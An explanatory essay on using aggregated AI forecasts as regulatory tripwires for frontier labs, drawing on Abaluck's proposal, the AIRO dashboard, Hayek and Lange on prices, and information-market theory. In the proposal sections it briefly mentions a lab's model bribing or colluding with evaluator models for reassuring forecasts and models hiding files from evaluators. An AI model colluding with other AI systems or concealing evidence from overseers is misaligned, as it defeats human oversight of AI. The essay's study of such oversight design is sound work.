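# Does Delegating AI Oversight to Forecast Aggregators Hide the Decision Procedures That Matter?

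## What it would mean for pooled forecasts to oversee AI

A forecast aggregator is a market, formula or computer program that combines many separate probability estimates into one number. Election-watchers and some companies have long used such numbers to estimate the chance that a candidate will win or that software will ship on time. Some AI governance researchers now want to use them to trigger regulatory action as well. A regulator would watch a pooled forecast of some disaster, and once the forecast passed a preset level, an AI developer would have to pause or submit to review. This would give the forecast part of the role that officials, committees and courts have elsewhere. The designers of such a system have to work out whether anyone could still see how its decisions are made.

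### Abaluck's proposal

The economist Jason Abaluck set out a detailed version of this kind of oversight in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026). He argues that AI companies do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe they might cause, so somebody outside has to restrain them. The usual plan is to act once a model has shown a dangerous capability, but that may be too late, whereas a forecast of the risk can rise before anything has gone wrong.

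Under the scheme, a government agency or its contractor first builds several AI forecasters, which Abaluck calls evaluators, on top of leading models. Each evaluator can read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable models). The evaluators run in secure computing environments with no outbound connection, since an evaluator built on one company's model could otherwise leak a rival's secrets to that company. To guard against collusion, the agency picks models of different origins and does not tell the laboratories which ones it uses. Abaluck worries that a capable model inside a laboratory might offer an evaluator something in return for a reassuring forecast.

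Each evaluator then independently estimates the probability of particular disasters within one, three, six and twelve months, assuming the laboratory continues its current or planned research. Abaluck's examples are a biological disaster after a model's deployment, and recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. A dashboard tracks the estimates over time. If it tracks several risks, a pre-specified rule combines the estimates into one headline figure. Abaluck suggests that the rule might take the highest.

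A high enough forecast probability of disaster triggers regulation. Abaluck thinks the most natural response is a pause on further frontier development, during which human auditors could examine the laboratory at length. The pause ends only when the forecast probability of disaster if development resumed has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Abaluck considers this built-in way to end the pause a merit of the scheme.

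He writes that a risk of extinction above 10% within the next year would demand immediate action, but that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. He leaves the choice of threshold to a separate analysis.

Abaluck wants every question to fix its condition, outcome, date, place and causal role as precisely as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, two exchanges where people bet on events. An appendix gives an example about GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. Forecasters would assume that OpenAI deploys GPT-7 before June 1, 2028 with general API access, so that outside developers can build on it, but without enhanced biological safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers who ask high-risk biology questions, and offering access in tiers. They would then estimate the probability that by June 1, 2029 an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere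 in the world kills at least one million people, with access to GPT-7 as a "but-for or substantial contributing factor". (A but-for factor is one without which the event would not have happened.)

To protect the laboratories' secrets, Abaluck would have the evaluators report only their probabilities and "sealed explanatory records" for the regulator to review. He does not describe what these records would contain, or say whether a laboratory could read the record behind a decision to stop its work.

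Before any of this takes effect, the agency would have to show that the evaluators keep up with proven human forecasters. Abaluck would test them on events frequent enough to score: release dates, the benchmark results of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, and how much one model can speed up the training of another. Until they pass, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, would supplement them. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, though how far that success carries over to less ordinary ones is not yet known.

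A public dashboard of roughly this kind already exists, though it has no regulatory force. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it in September 2026 as the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO. Four leading models answer the same questions, and the dashboard reports their unweighted median. At launch, the median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The models search the web but have no inside access. According to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model submits a short rationale and its key sources along with its probabilities.

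Markets could supply forecasts as well. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) want AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropists to fund markets on topics such as employment by occupation and AI benchmark scores, because few people now have a strong incentive to produce detailed forecasts of what AI will do. They want these markets to give students, firms and policymakers better information, and they do not propose that any price should trigger an action. Abaluck treats the idea as a complement to his own. He says evaluators should take market prices as one input, and laboratories could run internal markets in which employees trade with money the company gives them.

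### What the numbers mean

A probability forecast is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a specified event is. Unlike a phrase such as "a serious risk", it can be checked, though rarely against a single outcome. If a forecaster says 4% and the event happens, she may have been wrong or just unlucky. People can tell which by looking at a long run of her forecasts. About 20% of the events she gave a 20% chance should happen, and likewise for every other probability. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

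A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Researchers therefore also use measures that reward telling one case from another. Abaluck's accuracy figures use the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, always saying 30% in this town scores 0.21, and knowing for certain which days would be wet would score 0. Disasters on the scale of the GPT-7 question don't provide a series of outcomes to average over, so Abaluck wants the same evaluators to forecast more common events too.

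A prediction market produces its forecast through trading. In the simplest contract described in *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004), the buyer pays a price *p* and receives $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who believes the event has probability *q* expects to gain *q* − *p* on each contract. If she believes the probability is 60% and the price is 40 cents, she expects to make 20 cents, so she buys, and buying by traders like her pushes the price up. Observers read the settled price as a probability, which assumes that traders are neutral about risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that price and probability can differ when the event affects how much an extra dollar is worth to the traders, and a disaster with a million deaths could well be such an event.

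Their opening example began in July 2003, when the press reported that DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned a market in geopolitical events. Critics attacked it as "terrorism futures" and the agency dropped it. An offshore betting exchange then listed a contract that would pay $100 if Admiral John Poindexter of DARPA lost his post by the end of August. Early trading implied a 40% chance that he would. On July 31, the price jumped to around $80 within minutes of the first reports that Pentagon insiders expected him to resign, hours before the news was widely known. It then slid back toward $50 before closing at $96 on August 12, when Poindexter wrote that he would resign on August 29. Someone who watched only the price would have known almost at once that something had happened, but would have had to look elsewhere to find out what it was.

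### Four parts of a decision procedure

Before a laboratory's files can lead to an order to stop training, somebody has to settle four things: the question forecasters answer, the methods they use, the rule for pooling their forecasts, and the result that triggers the order. Together these make up the decision procedure. Changing any of them can reverse the decision even if the evidence stays the same.

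Which disasters count depends on how the forecast question is worded. An incident tied to GPT-7 that killed 900,000 people would not count under Abaluck's example. One that killed ten million would, but it would fall far below the bar for AIRO's headline forecast, which is around 800 million deaths. Under Abaluck's wording, some person or panel would also have to rule, after a real incident, on whether GPT-7 was a substantial factor. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh reject a similar question as a market contract, whether AI will have "caused" sales of a breakfast cereal to double, because nobody can observe the causation. Finally, Abaluck's question is about how likely disaster is if OpenAI deploys the model. As Alexander explains of conditional questions in general, this can differ from what the deployment would cause.

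The forecasters' methods are everything they do to get from evidence to a probability, including heuristics, or rules of thumb. Suppose two evaluators face a question like the one about GPT-7, covering one year. One starts from a base rate. No deliberate release of a pathogen in the past eighty years has killed a million people, so this evaluator applies a textbook formula for events with no recorded cases, 1/(*n* + 2), which for eighty years gives about 1.2% a year. The other breaks the disaster into steps: a 20% chance that a capable group makes the attempt, a 5% chance that the model supplies what the group lacks, and a 10% chance that the release then kills a million people. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. The numbers are invented, but gaps like this are familiar. Both methods are reasonable and the evaluators have read the same files, yet their answers differ by a factor of twelve. If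 the trigger for stopping the laboratory were 1%, only the base-rate evaluator's forecast would stop it.

Real forecasters differ by similar margins. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of human experts a question like AIRO's. The panel gave a 2% probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, a third of the models' 6%.

The next choice is the pooling rule, and AIRO's published figures show that it can determine whether a trigger fires. For 2050, AIRO's four models gave estimates from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the midpoint of the middle two, so the middle two add up to 12%, and the mean of all four must be about 5.25%. A trigger at 5.5% would therefore fire if the regulator used the median but not if it used the mean. A trigger at 7% would fire only if the regulator used the maximum.

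Abaluck's scheme needs two pooling rules. One combines different evaluators' forecasts of the same event, and he does not specify it. The other combines different risks into a headline figure, and he offers the maximum as an example. Three independent risks of 4% each give an 11.5% chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.96³ = 0.115), but their maximum is still 4%. Under this rule, a laboratory that ran many 4% risks would look safer than one that ran a single 5% risk.

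Finally, whoever sets the trigger must choose more than a percentage. They must choose a forecast horizon, because a 10% threshold is stricter for a twelve-month forecast than for a one-month forecast. A steady risk of 10% a month amounts to 72% over a year. They must also decide how long a forecast has to stay low before work resumes. Choosing the percentage itself requires a judgment about how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits of faster AI, which no forecaster can supply, however accurate. Abaluck describes forecasts as a key input to a cost-benefit test, so somebody else still has to weigh the costs and benefits.

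### Openness about the rule, the evidence and the reasoning

People who call for open decisions may want different things. They may want to know the rule, which includes the exact question, the pooling formula and the trigger. They may also want the evidence the forecasters read, or the reasoning that led from that evidence to a forecast of 4% rather than 1% or 15%.

An institution can offer one of these without the others. A criminal jury works under published rules and hears the evidence in open court, but gives no reasons for its verdict. On a prediction market, everyone can read the contract and the price, but traders can keep private what they know and why they trade.

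Abaluck's regulator could publish the whole rule, including the exact trigger value. The public could not see the evidence, which consists of trade secrets. The reasoning would go into the sealed records, and the regulator could read whatever those records contain. Part of this secrecy protects the scheme itself, because a laboratory that knew which models were judging it could influence them more easily. AIRO can be more open because it has no secrets to keep. It has published its questions and its pooling rule, and others can read the web pages its models consult.

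Openness about reasoning is the hardest of these to pin down. A forecaster can attach a rationale, meaning the facts, reasons and models offered in support of a forecast. The rationale may describe how the forecaster arrived at the number, or it may be a plausible justification for a number produced some other way. A regulator who unseals a record and finds a clear rationale still has to decide which it is.

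Who can see the records also matters. A regulator needs enough information to notice a faulty forecast, a laboratory under a pause needs enough to contest it, and the public needs enough to judge whether the regulator is doing its job. The sealed records meet at most the regulator's need.

### The argument against delegation

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raised a version of this worry in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They wrote that a tipster who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people are free to ignore them. But a policymaker who restricts what people may do based on a probability has to be able to explain that probability to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They argued that no good explanation exists for probabilities of extinction by AI, because there are no similar past events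 to count and no theory to calculate from, so the numbers are guesses. They pointed to a months-long tournament in 2022 in which the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The forecasters' written rationales, as Narayanan and Kapoor read them, were mostly ordinary speculation.

Others accept part of this. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that experts rely on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence, but says these may be the best evidence available. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk, but had more sympathy for their essay than most people who share her concern. She argues that science is slow because it admits only certain kinds of evidence, but that this restriction gives people with very different starting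 assumptions something they can agree on.

The case against delegating oversight to a forecast aggregator can do without the claim that the numbers are baseless. It would apply even to forecasters who are right most of the time. It has four premises:

1. The safety decision follows the pooled number.
2. The pooled number does not show the methods behind it.
3. Those methods determine where the number errs.
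4. Overseers cannot find or correct such errors without seeing the methods.

If all four hold, then delegation loses something that oversight needs, namely the means to find a mistake and put it right.

How closely the decision follows the forecast depends on what the forecast triggers. Abaluck's summary calls the forecast a tripwire for "regulatory oversight", which might mean only that officials start asking questions. In that case people still make the decision. He later describes a pause that lifts only if the forecasts fall, so the auditors' verdict alone could not end it. The auditors might persuade the evaluators, if the evaluators read the audit, but the pause would still depend on the forecasts. AIRO binds nobody, so the premise would apply to it only if officials began to defer to it out of habit.

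The claim that the number does not show the methods behind it rests almost entirely on arithmetic. Countless sets of four forecasts have a median of 6%, and forecasters can reach each of those forecasts by many lines of reasoning. But an institution can publish more than the number. Whether the institution also leaves those methods hidden depends on what accompanies the forecasts, who may read it, and whether it accurately describes how the forecasters worked.

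The two imaginary evaluators illustrate how methods determine where forecasts go wrong. The one that starts from a base rate will be slow to react when a new capability breaks with the past, while the one that multiplies the probabilities of steps will miss any route to disaster that it did not list. If a regulator pools the two, their mistakes may partly cancel. But if it pools five evaluators that all start from the same base rate, their errors are correlated, meaning that they go wrong on the same questions in the same direction, and no average or median will remove the shared mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to pooled forecasts of AI risk, since most of the forecasters may have the same biases. Abaluck asks for evaluators of different origins to prevent collusion, but such evaluators can still share a rule of thumb. A forecast can also fail because a laboratory or one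 of its models hid the relevant files, a danger that Abaluck thinks nobody can entirely prevent.

Defenders of forecasting are most likely to reject the last premise. People rely on thermometers they can't explain, because they can compare the readings with other thermometers and with the weather. An overseer might likewise compare forecasts with events, notice that events an evaluator gives a 5% chance happen 15% of the time, and correct for it without learning the cause. Much then depends on whether scores on release dates and benchmark results are evidence of how accurate forecasts of a disaster with a million deaths are. The premise can also fail if overseers who see the methods are no better at spotting the errors in them.

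Finally, the conclusion that delegation loses something depends on a comparison between the aggregator and whoever would otherwise decide. Officials and expert committees also use heuristics, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that people have a limited ability to explain their intuitive reasoning. A committee's written reasons may not disclose how its members made up their minds, but they do give critics specific arguments to challenge.

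## What the socialist calculation debate says about knowledge hidden in prices

The socialist calculation debate began in the 1920s over whether a government that owned every mine and factory could put them to sensible use without market prices. During this debate, the economist Friedrich Hayek developed his view of how prices work. When the price of tin rises, a factory owner can respond sensibly without finding out why, and Hayek thought this was one of the great strengths of markets. If forecasts of disaster work in the same way, overseers may not need to see the methods behind them, and the argument against delegation loses its last premise.

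### Mises on planning without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the dispute with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He conceded that officials in a socialist state could see what consumers want, because people would swap their rations and a cigar might trade for five cigarettes. Officials could also decide, without any calculation, that the country would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil. But he argued that they could not calculate how best to produce the wine.

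Mises's main example is a railroad. Officials can count the hours of labor and the tons of iron and coal that a new line would use and save. But they can't subtract tons of coal from hours of labor, so they can't tell whether the line is worth building. In a market economy, all these things have prices, so a railroad company can add them up in money. The price of iron also reflects what its other users would pay. If the company can't cover the cost of its iron, someone else probably has a better use for it. A state that owns all the iron never buys or sells any, so iron has no price, and officials have to rely on what Mises called "vague estimates".

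Mises accepted that a farmer choosing between more pasture and more hunting could decide without prices, because the farmer can follow each process from start to finish. He also acknowledged that prices leave out whatever nobody trades, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil. He thought people had to weigh such things for themselves and were able to do so.

Some socialists proposed hours of labor as the common unit. Mises replied with an example of two products, P and Q, that each take ten hours to make. P takes eight hours of work plus two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to produce. Q takes nine hours of work plus one unit of the same material. The ten-hour totals don't show that P uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce. Even if everybody agreed on how to calculate the totals, they would mislead anyone who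 used them to choose between P and Q.

### Lange and Lerner's reply

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could have prices without markets in machines and raw materials. His scheme, as the essay *Capitalism as socialism* describes it, keeps genuine markets for consumer goods and labor but not for capital goods, which the public owns. A planning board announces the prices of capital goods instead. According to Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, factory managers must treat the prices as fixed, choose the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until the cost of one more unit, the marginal cost, equals the price of the product.

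The board then corrects its prices by trial and error. Suppose it announces a steel price of $500 a ton. Factories ask for 12 million tons and steel mills offer 10 million, so the board raises the price. At $560, factories ask for 11 million tons and mills offer the same amount, so the board stops. Hayek and another economist, Lionel Robbins, had argued that planners would have to solve thousands of equations at once, which nobody could do in practice. Lange thought his board would find the solution without writing the equations down.

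Abba Lerner, a fellow supporter of socialist planning, found a mistake in the first version of the rules, under which managers had to produce at the lowest average cost and the price had to equal that average. In *A Note on Socialist Economics*, Lerner (1936) pointed out that a plant with more equipment than it needs might have an average cost of, say, $10 a unit, although one more unit would cost only $4. If somebody would pay $6 for that unit, it would be wasteful not to make it. Lange's 1938 book uses the marginal-cost rule instead.

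Lerner's wider complaint was that Lange had copied the features of a perfectly competitive market without asking which of them did any good. Designers of forecasting systems could make the same mistake and build one that resembles an exchange without doing what makes exchanges useful.

Lange's board only needs to know that factory managers want more steel than the mills will supply, not why they want it. Lange and Hayek therefore both relied on prices that leave out the reasons, although they disagreed about who could find the right prices.

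### Hayek's tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that planners' main difficulty was a lack of knowledge. Finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if they had all the facts, but the facts are never in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows of a machine that stands idle. Statistics can't convey all this to a central office, because they lump together things whose differences in location and quality may determine what someone should do.

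Most of Hayek's examples are facts that people could state if asked. He also mentions the skills people learn on the job after formal training, which are harder to put into words. Later writers put more emphasis on such tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot express. The distinction matters for oversight because a regulator can at least ask for the facts that people are able to state.

Prices let people use one another's knowledge without sharing it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a new use for it. A few people who know about the change bid for tin, and its price rises. Other users use less or switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer, so the users of those substitutes adjust too. Hardly anyone involved knows why tin became scarcer, and Hayek compared them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

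Hayek considered it "very significant" that the cause of a tin shortage does not matter to the people who use tin. A company that makes tin cans already knows how easily it could switch to glass, but not how much other people now want the tin. Its best response is the same whether a mine has flooded or a new industry has started buying tin, so it loses nothing when the price leaves out the cause.

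That argument is most convincing for small adjustments that a company can easily reverse. If the company were thinking of rebuilding its factory to make glass jars, it would want to know whether the mine will reopen next month. Similarly, Lange wrote in 1967 that current prices are a poor guide to long-term investment because they reflect current conditions, which the investment will change.

Hayek had also attacked Lange's scheme directly in 1940. Cottrell and Cockshott recount his argument that conditions change constantly and that prices set by a central board could not keep up. Kowalik (1987) reports in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that Lange received the article that summer and promised to reply in the autumn, but did not do so for a quarter of a century. In 1945 Lange declined to revise his book for a second edition because his views had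 moved too far from it. Kowalik thinks the most likely explanation is that Lange had come to favor a mixed economy with real markets.

When Lange finally answered, in 1967, he argued that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, which made the market a slow computing device from before the electronic age. He admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check its forecasts against what happened in real markets. But he dealt mainly with the difficulty of solving the equations, while Hayek's complaint was that no one has all the facts that go into them.

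### The least communication that will do

Hayek did not prove that prices reduce how much people need to know, and the only alternative he considered was central planning. In the 1960s and 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had studied with Hayek, developed a way to measure how much communication a system for allocating resources needs.

Albrecht (2023), in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, explains the measure with three buyers, who value a good at $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers, whose costs are $0, $1 and $2. An oracle who knows all this announces a price of $1.50 and tells the $3 and $2 buyers and the $0 and $1 sellers to trade, and the other two people not to. Each person then checks privately whether the instruction suits them at that price. If all six accept, an outsider doesn't need to trust the oracle to know that the right people are trading.

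The oracle has to announce six numbers: the price and five people's trades. The sixth person's trade follows from the other five. The communication a task needs is the size of the smallest announcement that always works. Using a price doesn't reduce communication in a market this small, since the six people could have stated one valuation each. Prices reduce communication in larger economies, where each person would otherwise have to describe their preferences over many quantities of many goods.

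Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, proved that no method needs fewer numbers than competitive prices to confirm that an allocation is efficient, meaning that no change could help one person without hurting another. According to Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (2006), this result requires convex preferences, which roughly means that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, and a continuity condition that prevents a method from packing many numbers into one. Jordan's *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely* (1982) added that, under some further technical conditions, competition is the only such method that achieves the minimum while leaving everyone at least as well off as they began. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, showed that Mount and Reiter's result is true under some definitions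 of informational efficiency and false under others, although he thought the most appealing definition was one that made it true.

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, removed the restrictions on preferences and on methods. They assumed that people can compensate one another with money, so an efficient allocation is one with the greatest total value. They proved that, even if nobody mentions a price, any exchange of messages that finds such an allocation must also reveal prices at which everyone would choose what the allocation gives them. The result holds even if everybody is honest and follows instructions, so it does not depend on the profit motive.

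A small example from Segal shows why. Ann and Ben each value an object at $0, $1, $2 or $3, and it should go to whoever values it more. If both state their values, they send four bits (yes-or-no signals) in total. They can manage with two. Ann says "low" if her value is $0 or $1 and "high" otherwise, and Ben then announces who gets the object. Fewer than two would not be enough, because then only one of them would have spoken. Each of the four possible conversations reveals exactly one price that fits everything an outsider has learned:

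| Ann's message | Who gets the object | Ann's value | Ben's value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ann | $0 or $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Low | Ben | $0 or $1 | $1, $2 or $3 | $1 |
| High | Ann | $2 or $3 | $0, $1 or $2 | $2 |
| High | Ben | $2 or $3 | $3 | $3 |

In the second row, for instance, $1 is the only price that Ben would certainly pay and Ann would certainly not exceed. The outsider still can't tell exactly how much Ann wants the object and learns nothing about why, but doesn't need to know either to give the object to the right person.

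Prices don't always keep communication short, however. In an auction of radio licenses, a license for one city may be worth more to a company that also holds the license for a neighboring city, so bidders care about bundles. *L* licenses can form 2<sup>*L*</sup> − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion for 30 licenses. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing an efficient result can require as much communication as describing one bidder's complete preferences. If the items are substitutes in a particular technical sense, one price per item is enough and bidders can find the prices fairly quickly. The economy of knowledge that Hayek admired therefore depends on what people are allocating.

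Sometimes an authority can do without prices. Segal describes a public good that each person may or may not value, independently of the others. Suppose a park costs $500 and each of 1,000 residents has a 60% chance of valuing it at $1. About 600 will, so a mayor who builds it without asking anyone will almost certainly be right. To prove that it was worth building, she would have to identify 500 residents willing to pay a dollar each. Segal suggests that this may justify some government provision of public goods. The mayor's decision is easy to explain, although it rests on a general estimate and uses nobody's local knowledge.

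### Whether computers change the answer

Economists still disagree about who won the original debate. In what Cottrell and Cockshott call the standard version, Lange won by showing that planners could find the right prices. In the revised version, which the economist Don Lavoie stated most fully in 1985, the two sides were addressing different problems. Lange was looking for the best use of known technology to satisfy known tastes, while Mises and Hayek were concerned with how people discover new methods as conditions keep changing. If so, faster computers would not help, because nobody could write down the right equations for them to solve.

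Cottrell, an economist, and Cockshott, a computer scientist, reject both versions. They argued in 1993 that existing computers could plan an economy using hours of labor as the unit of account, with consumers' choices guiding production. They would count an hour of skilled work as more than an hour of simple work, because training takes labor too. They agreed with Hayek that slow calculations would be fatal, but thought theirs would be fast enough. To support discovery, they proposed setting aside part of society's labor for experiments. Two or more agencies would allocate it, so that an inventor turned down by one could try another.

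They also questioned whether planners needed a common unit. A butterfly looking for nectar weighs the energy that different wing movements use against the food they may bring, and its nervous system does this without arithmetic. They suggested that artificial neural networks might help to plan an economy in a similar way. But their evidence that butterflies compute well is the survival of the species, which took a very long run of trials, longer than a planner has. A plan from a neural network might also lack the itemized costs that let an outsider check a railroad company's sums.

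Others were less impressed by computers. In a foreword to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev repeats the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to finish and check a single year's plan.

AI has revived the debate over central planning. In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked on Twitter whether Hayek would have been happy with central planning if planners had vastly more computing power. Albrecht replied that markets need the least communication regardless of computing power, so a planner could at best imitate them. But the theorems behind this argument only rank methods by how much communication they need. They don't establish how much a planner can handle. If an AI system can read everything a company writes down, it may not matter that a price would have conveyed the information more briefly.

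Albrecht's other argument is harder to answer with computing power. People cannot always put what they know or want into words, and entrepreneurs imagine products that appear in nobody's data. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* reports the economist Peter Boettke's view that Hayek went beyond Mises by arguing that planners would lack the information they needed even if everyone had good incentives. An AI planner might read far more records than a Soviet ministry could, but this would not help with knowledge that people create only by trading and experimenting.

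### From tin to AI oversight

Hayek's argument gives overseers a reason to tolerate some unexplained forecasts. An engineer who has watched many training runs may sense that a model is behaving oddly before she can say what is wrong. If a regulator accepted only documented reasons, she would have to keep quiet or invent a reason. In an internal market like the one Abaluck suggests, she could bet on her suspicion and move the price.

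But Hayek thought others could benefit from people's local knowledge only if those people made the decisions themselves or took an active part in them, so he did not want them to turn it into a number and send it to a central office. In a laboratory, that would suggest letting the engineer halt the training run. A regulator who sees only the market price learns that somebody is worried, but not the reasons the engineer could have given. The regulator could accept unexplained forecasts and still ask for whatever reasons people can give. Defenders of markets might object that officials would then trust articulate forecasters over better-informed ones. Officials can reduce that risk by keeping track of who turns out to be right.

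The argument from unspoken knowledge applies less strongly to Abaluck's evaluators, because they read only what a laboratory has recorded. They may still notice patterns in those records that they cannot put into words.

A bigger difference is that a regulator has to choose a remedy for someone else's conduct, and the right remedy depends on why the forecast rose. A buyer of tin only adjusts his own purchases, so he doesn't need to know why the price changed. Suppose the forecast probability of a biological disaster rises from 2% to 6%. If the laboratory has weakened the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, it should restore that training. If a thief has copied the model, pausing development will do little good. If the evaluators have misread a file, the laboratory has nothing to fix.

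Abaluck can reply that his scheme settles the response in advance. The regulator orders a pause, and auditors then look for the cause. This is a good answer when delay is dangerous and the pause is short. It doesn't help with ending the pause, because a laboratory that doesn't know what raised the forecast has to guess what would lower it. Separate forecasts for theft, weak safeguards and other causes would narrow the search, but they would also restore some of the explanation that the single number left out.

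A trigger also magnifies small errors. If the price of tin is 5% too high, thousands of companies use slightly too little tin, and those with good substitutes cut back the most. If the trigger is 10% and a forecast that should have been 9% comes out at 11%, an entire laboratory stops work. A regulator could respond in steps, perhaps with extra inspections at 5% and a pause only at 10%. That would make most mistakes less disruptive, but a small error near 10% could still cause a pause.

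Abaluck's evaluators are also an odd fit for Hayek's argument because they are so centralized. In some ways they are more centralized than Lange's board, which only watched for shortages and never looked inside the factories. Officials choose the evaluators and the questions, and each evaluator reads the laboratories' files directly, which is closer to Lange's computer of 1967. Nobody in the tin market can fully explain the price, because nobody has all the facts behind it. But an evaluator has the relevant files, so a regulator can reasonably ask which files mattered.

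Hayek himself accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge. Whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is largely a scientific question, and laboratories record far more of their work than a 1940s shipper did, so reading those records in one place may be sensible. But this is a reason to rely on the evaluators as experts, and people usually expect experts to answer questions. Hayek added that relying on experts only shifts the difficulty to selecting them. To select evaluators, an agency would have to look at their records, their reasoning or both.

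Tin traders and Lange's board also find out quickly when they are wrong. A trader who misjudges the market loses money, and a board that sets the price of steel too low soon faces a shortage. Both can correct such mistakes without understanding the cause. But if the estimated probability of a disaster is too low, the first clear sign of the error may be the disaster itself, and if it is too high and the laboratory pauses, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Scoring the evaluators on more common events, as Abaluck proposes, helps only if their skill carries over to disasters.

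Finally, the theorems about prices concern people who each know their own preferences, as Ann and Ben do, whereas forecasters of a disaster are all estimating the same thing. Segal gives the example of an object that is worth the same to everyone, although each person has only a clue to its value. Any allocation of the object is efficient, so allocating it requires no communication, but finding out its value could require everyone's clues. He concluded that proposals to have prediction markets take over managers' work of gathering information and making decisions had no theoretical foundation. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) argues that competitive prices may also reveal costly information only in part, because if they revealed all of it, nobody would earn anything by collecting it.

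Defenders of prediction markets can fairly answer that people traded tin successfully for centuries before anyone proved a theorem about it. Prediction markets might also work well without a general guarantee. The case for them would then depend on how well particular markets combine what their traders know, which Hayek's tin example doesn't show.

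## What a market price reveals about its traders' information and methods

Trading can combine people's knowledge only if what each person knows moves the price in a way that the others can interpret. This depends partly on what the contract pays out on. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2004) identifies the contracts for which trading in a simplified prediction market reliably leads to the right answer. With other contracts, trading can stop at a price that reveals nothing, even though the traders together know the answer.

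### One private fact each

The simplified market has *n* traders, and each privately knows whether one statement is true. This knowledge is written as a bit, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Together the bits determine whether the contract will pay $1 or nothing. The traders share a prior, meaning that before they see their own bits, they agree on the probability of each combination of bits.

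In each round, every trader puts one contract up for sale and bids what she thinks a contract is worth, which is the probability she gives to the event. The price is the mean of the bids. Traders who bid more than the price end up buying, and those who bid less end up selling. Everyone sees the price but not the individual bids, and rules out every combination of bits that would have led to a different price. They keep bidding this way until the bids stop changing.

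Suppose two traders, Alice and Bob, each hold a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A contract pays $1 if at least one bit is 1, and its price is the average of their bids. A trader with a 1 knows the contract will pay and bids $1, while a trader with a 0 bids 50 cents because it will pay only if the other trader has a 1. If Alice has a 0 and Bob has a 1, the price is 75 cents. Alice can infer that Bob bid $1, so both bid $1 in the next round. If both have a 0, the first price is 50 cents, each infers that the other has a 0, and the price falls to $0.

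Now suppose the contract pays if exactly one bit is 1. If Alice has a 1, it pays if Bob has a 0, and if she has a 0, it pays if Bob has a 1. Each case is 50% likely, so she bids 50 cents whichever bit she has, and so does Bob. Neither learns anything about the other's bit from the 50-cent price, so they bid the same again. They will never find out by trading whether the contract pays, even though either of them could settle the question by telling the other their bit.

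| Alice's bit | Bob's bit | "At least one": first price | "At least one": final price | "Exactly one": every price | "Exactly one": true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 | $0 |
| 0 | 1 | $0.75 | $1 | $0.50 | $1 |
| 1 | 0 | $0.75 | $1 | $0.50 | $1 |
| 1 | 1 | $1 | $1 | $0.50 | $0 |

### Which contracts are reliable

Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that the price always reaches the right value, whatever the prior, if the contract's payoff is a weighted threshold function. This means that each bit *x*<sub>*i*</sub> has a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, positive or negative, and the contract pays if

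*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub> ≥ *t*

for some fixed level *t*. "At least one bit is 1" has this form, with every weight and *t* equal to 1. So does "at least three of these five warning signs are present", or a scorecard on which a failed security audit counts double. (These weights belong to the contract and are separate from the traders' wealth, which also affects prices in real markets.)

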